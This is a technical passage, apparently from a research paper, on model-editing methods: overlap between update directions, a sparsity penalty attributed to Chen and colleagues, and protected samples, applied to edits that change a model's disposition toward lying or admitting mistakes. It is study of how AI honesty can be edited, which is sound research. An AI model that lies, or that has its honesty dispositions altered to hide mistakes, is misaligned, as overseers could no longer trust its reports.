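Here r is the change each edit is meant to make in the layer's output, and v is the row of the update, which comes from the key. When the overlap is large and positive, the updates reinforce each other and disturb other knowledge more. Chen and colleagues try to reduce it with a penalty that makes each r nonzero in as few entries as possible, so that edits with different content use different entries. This would help less with edits for a single disposition, because they share their content. The overlap would then stay small only if the keys overlapped little, but the more an edit generalises from one lie to another, the more its keys have to overlap.

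Adding conversations to the protected sample would solve part of the problem, but every new direction in the sample leaves fewer directions for edits. The added conversations could also protect behaviour that the edit is meant to change. For example, an edit that makes a model admit its mistakes has to change its behaviour in ordinary conversations, including some it has never seen. The sample would need to include false accusations but leave out justified complaints, and if the two have nearly the same keys, the projection also removes most of the intended edit.
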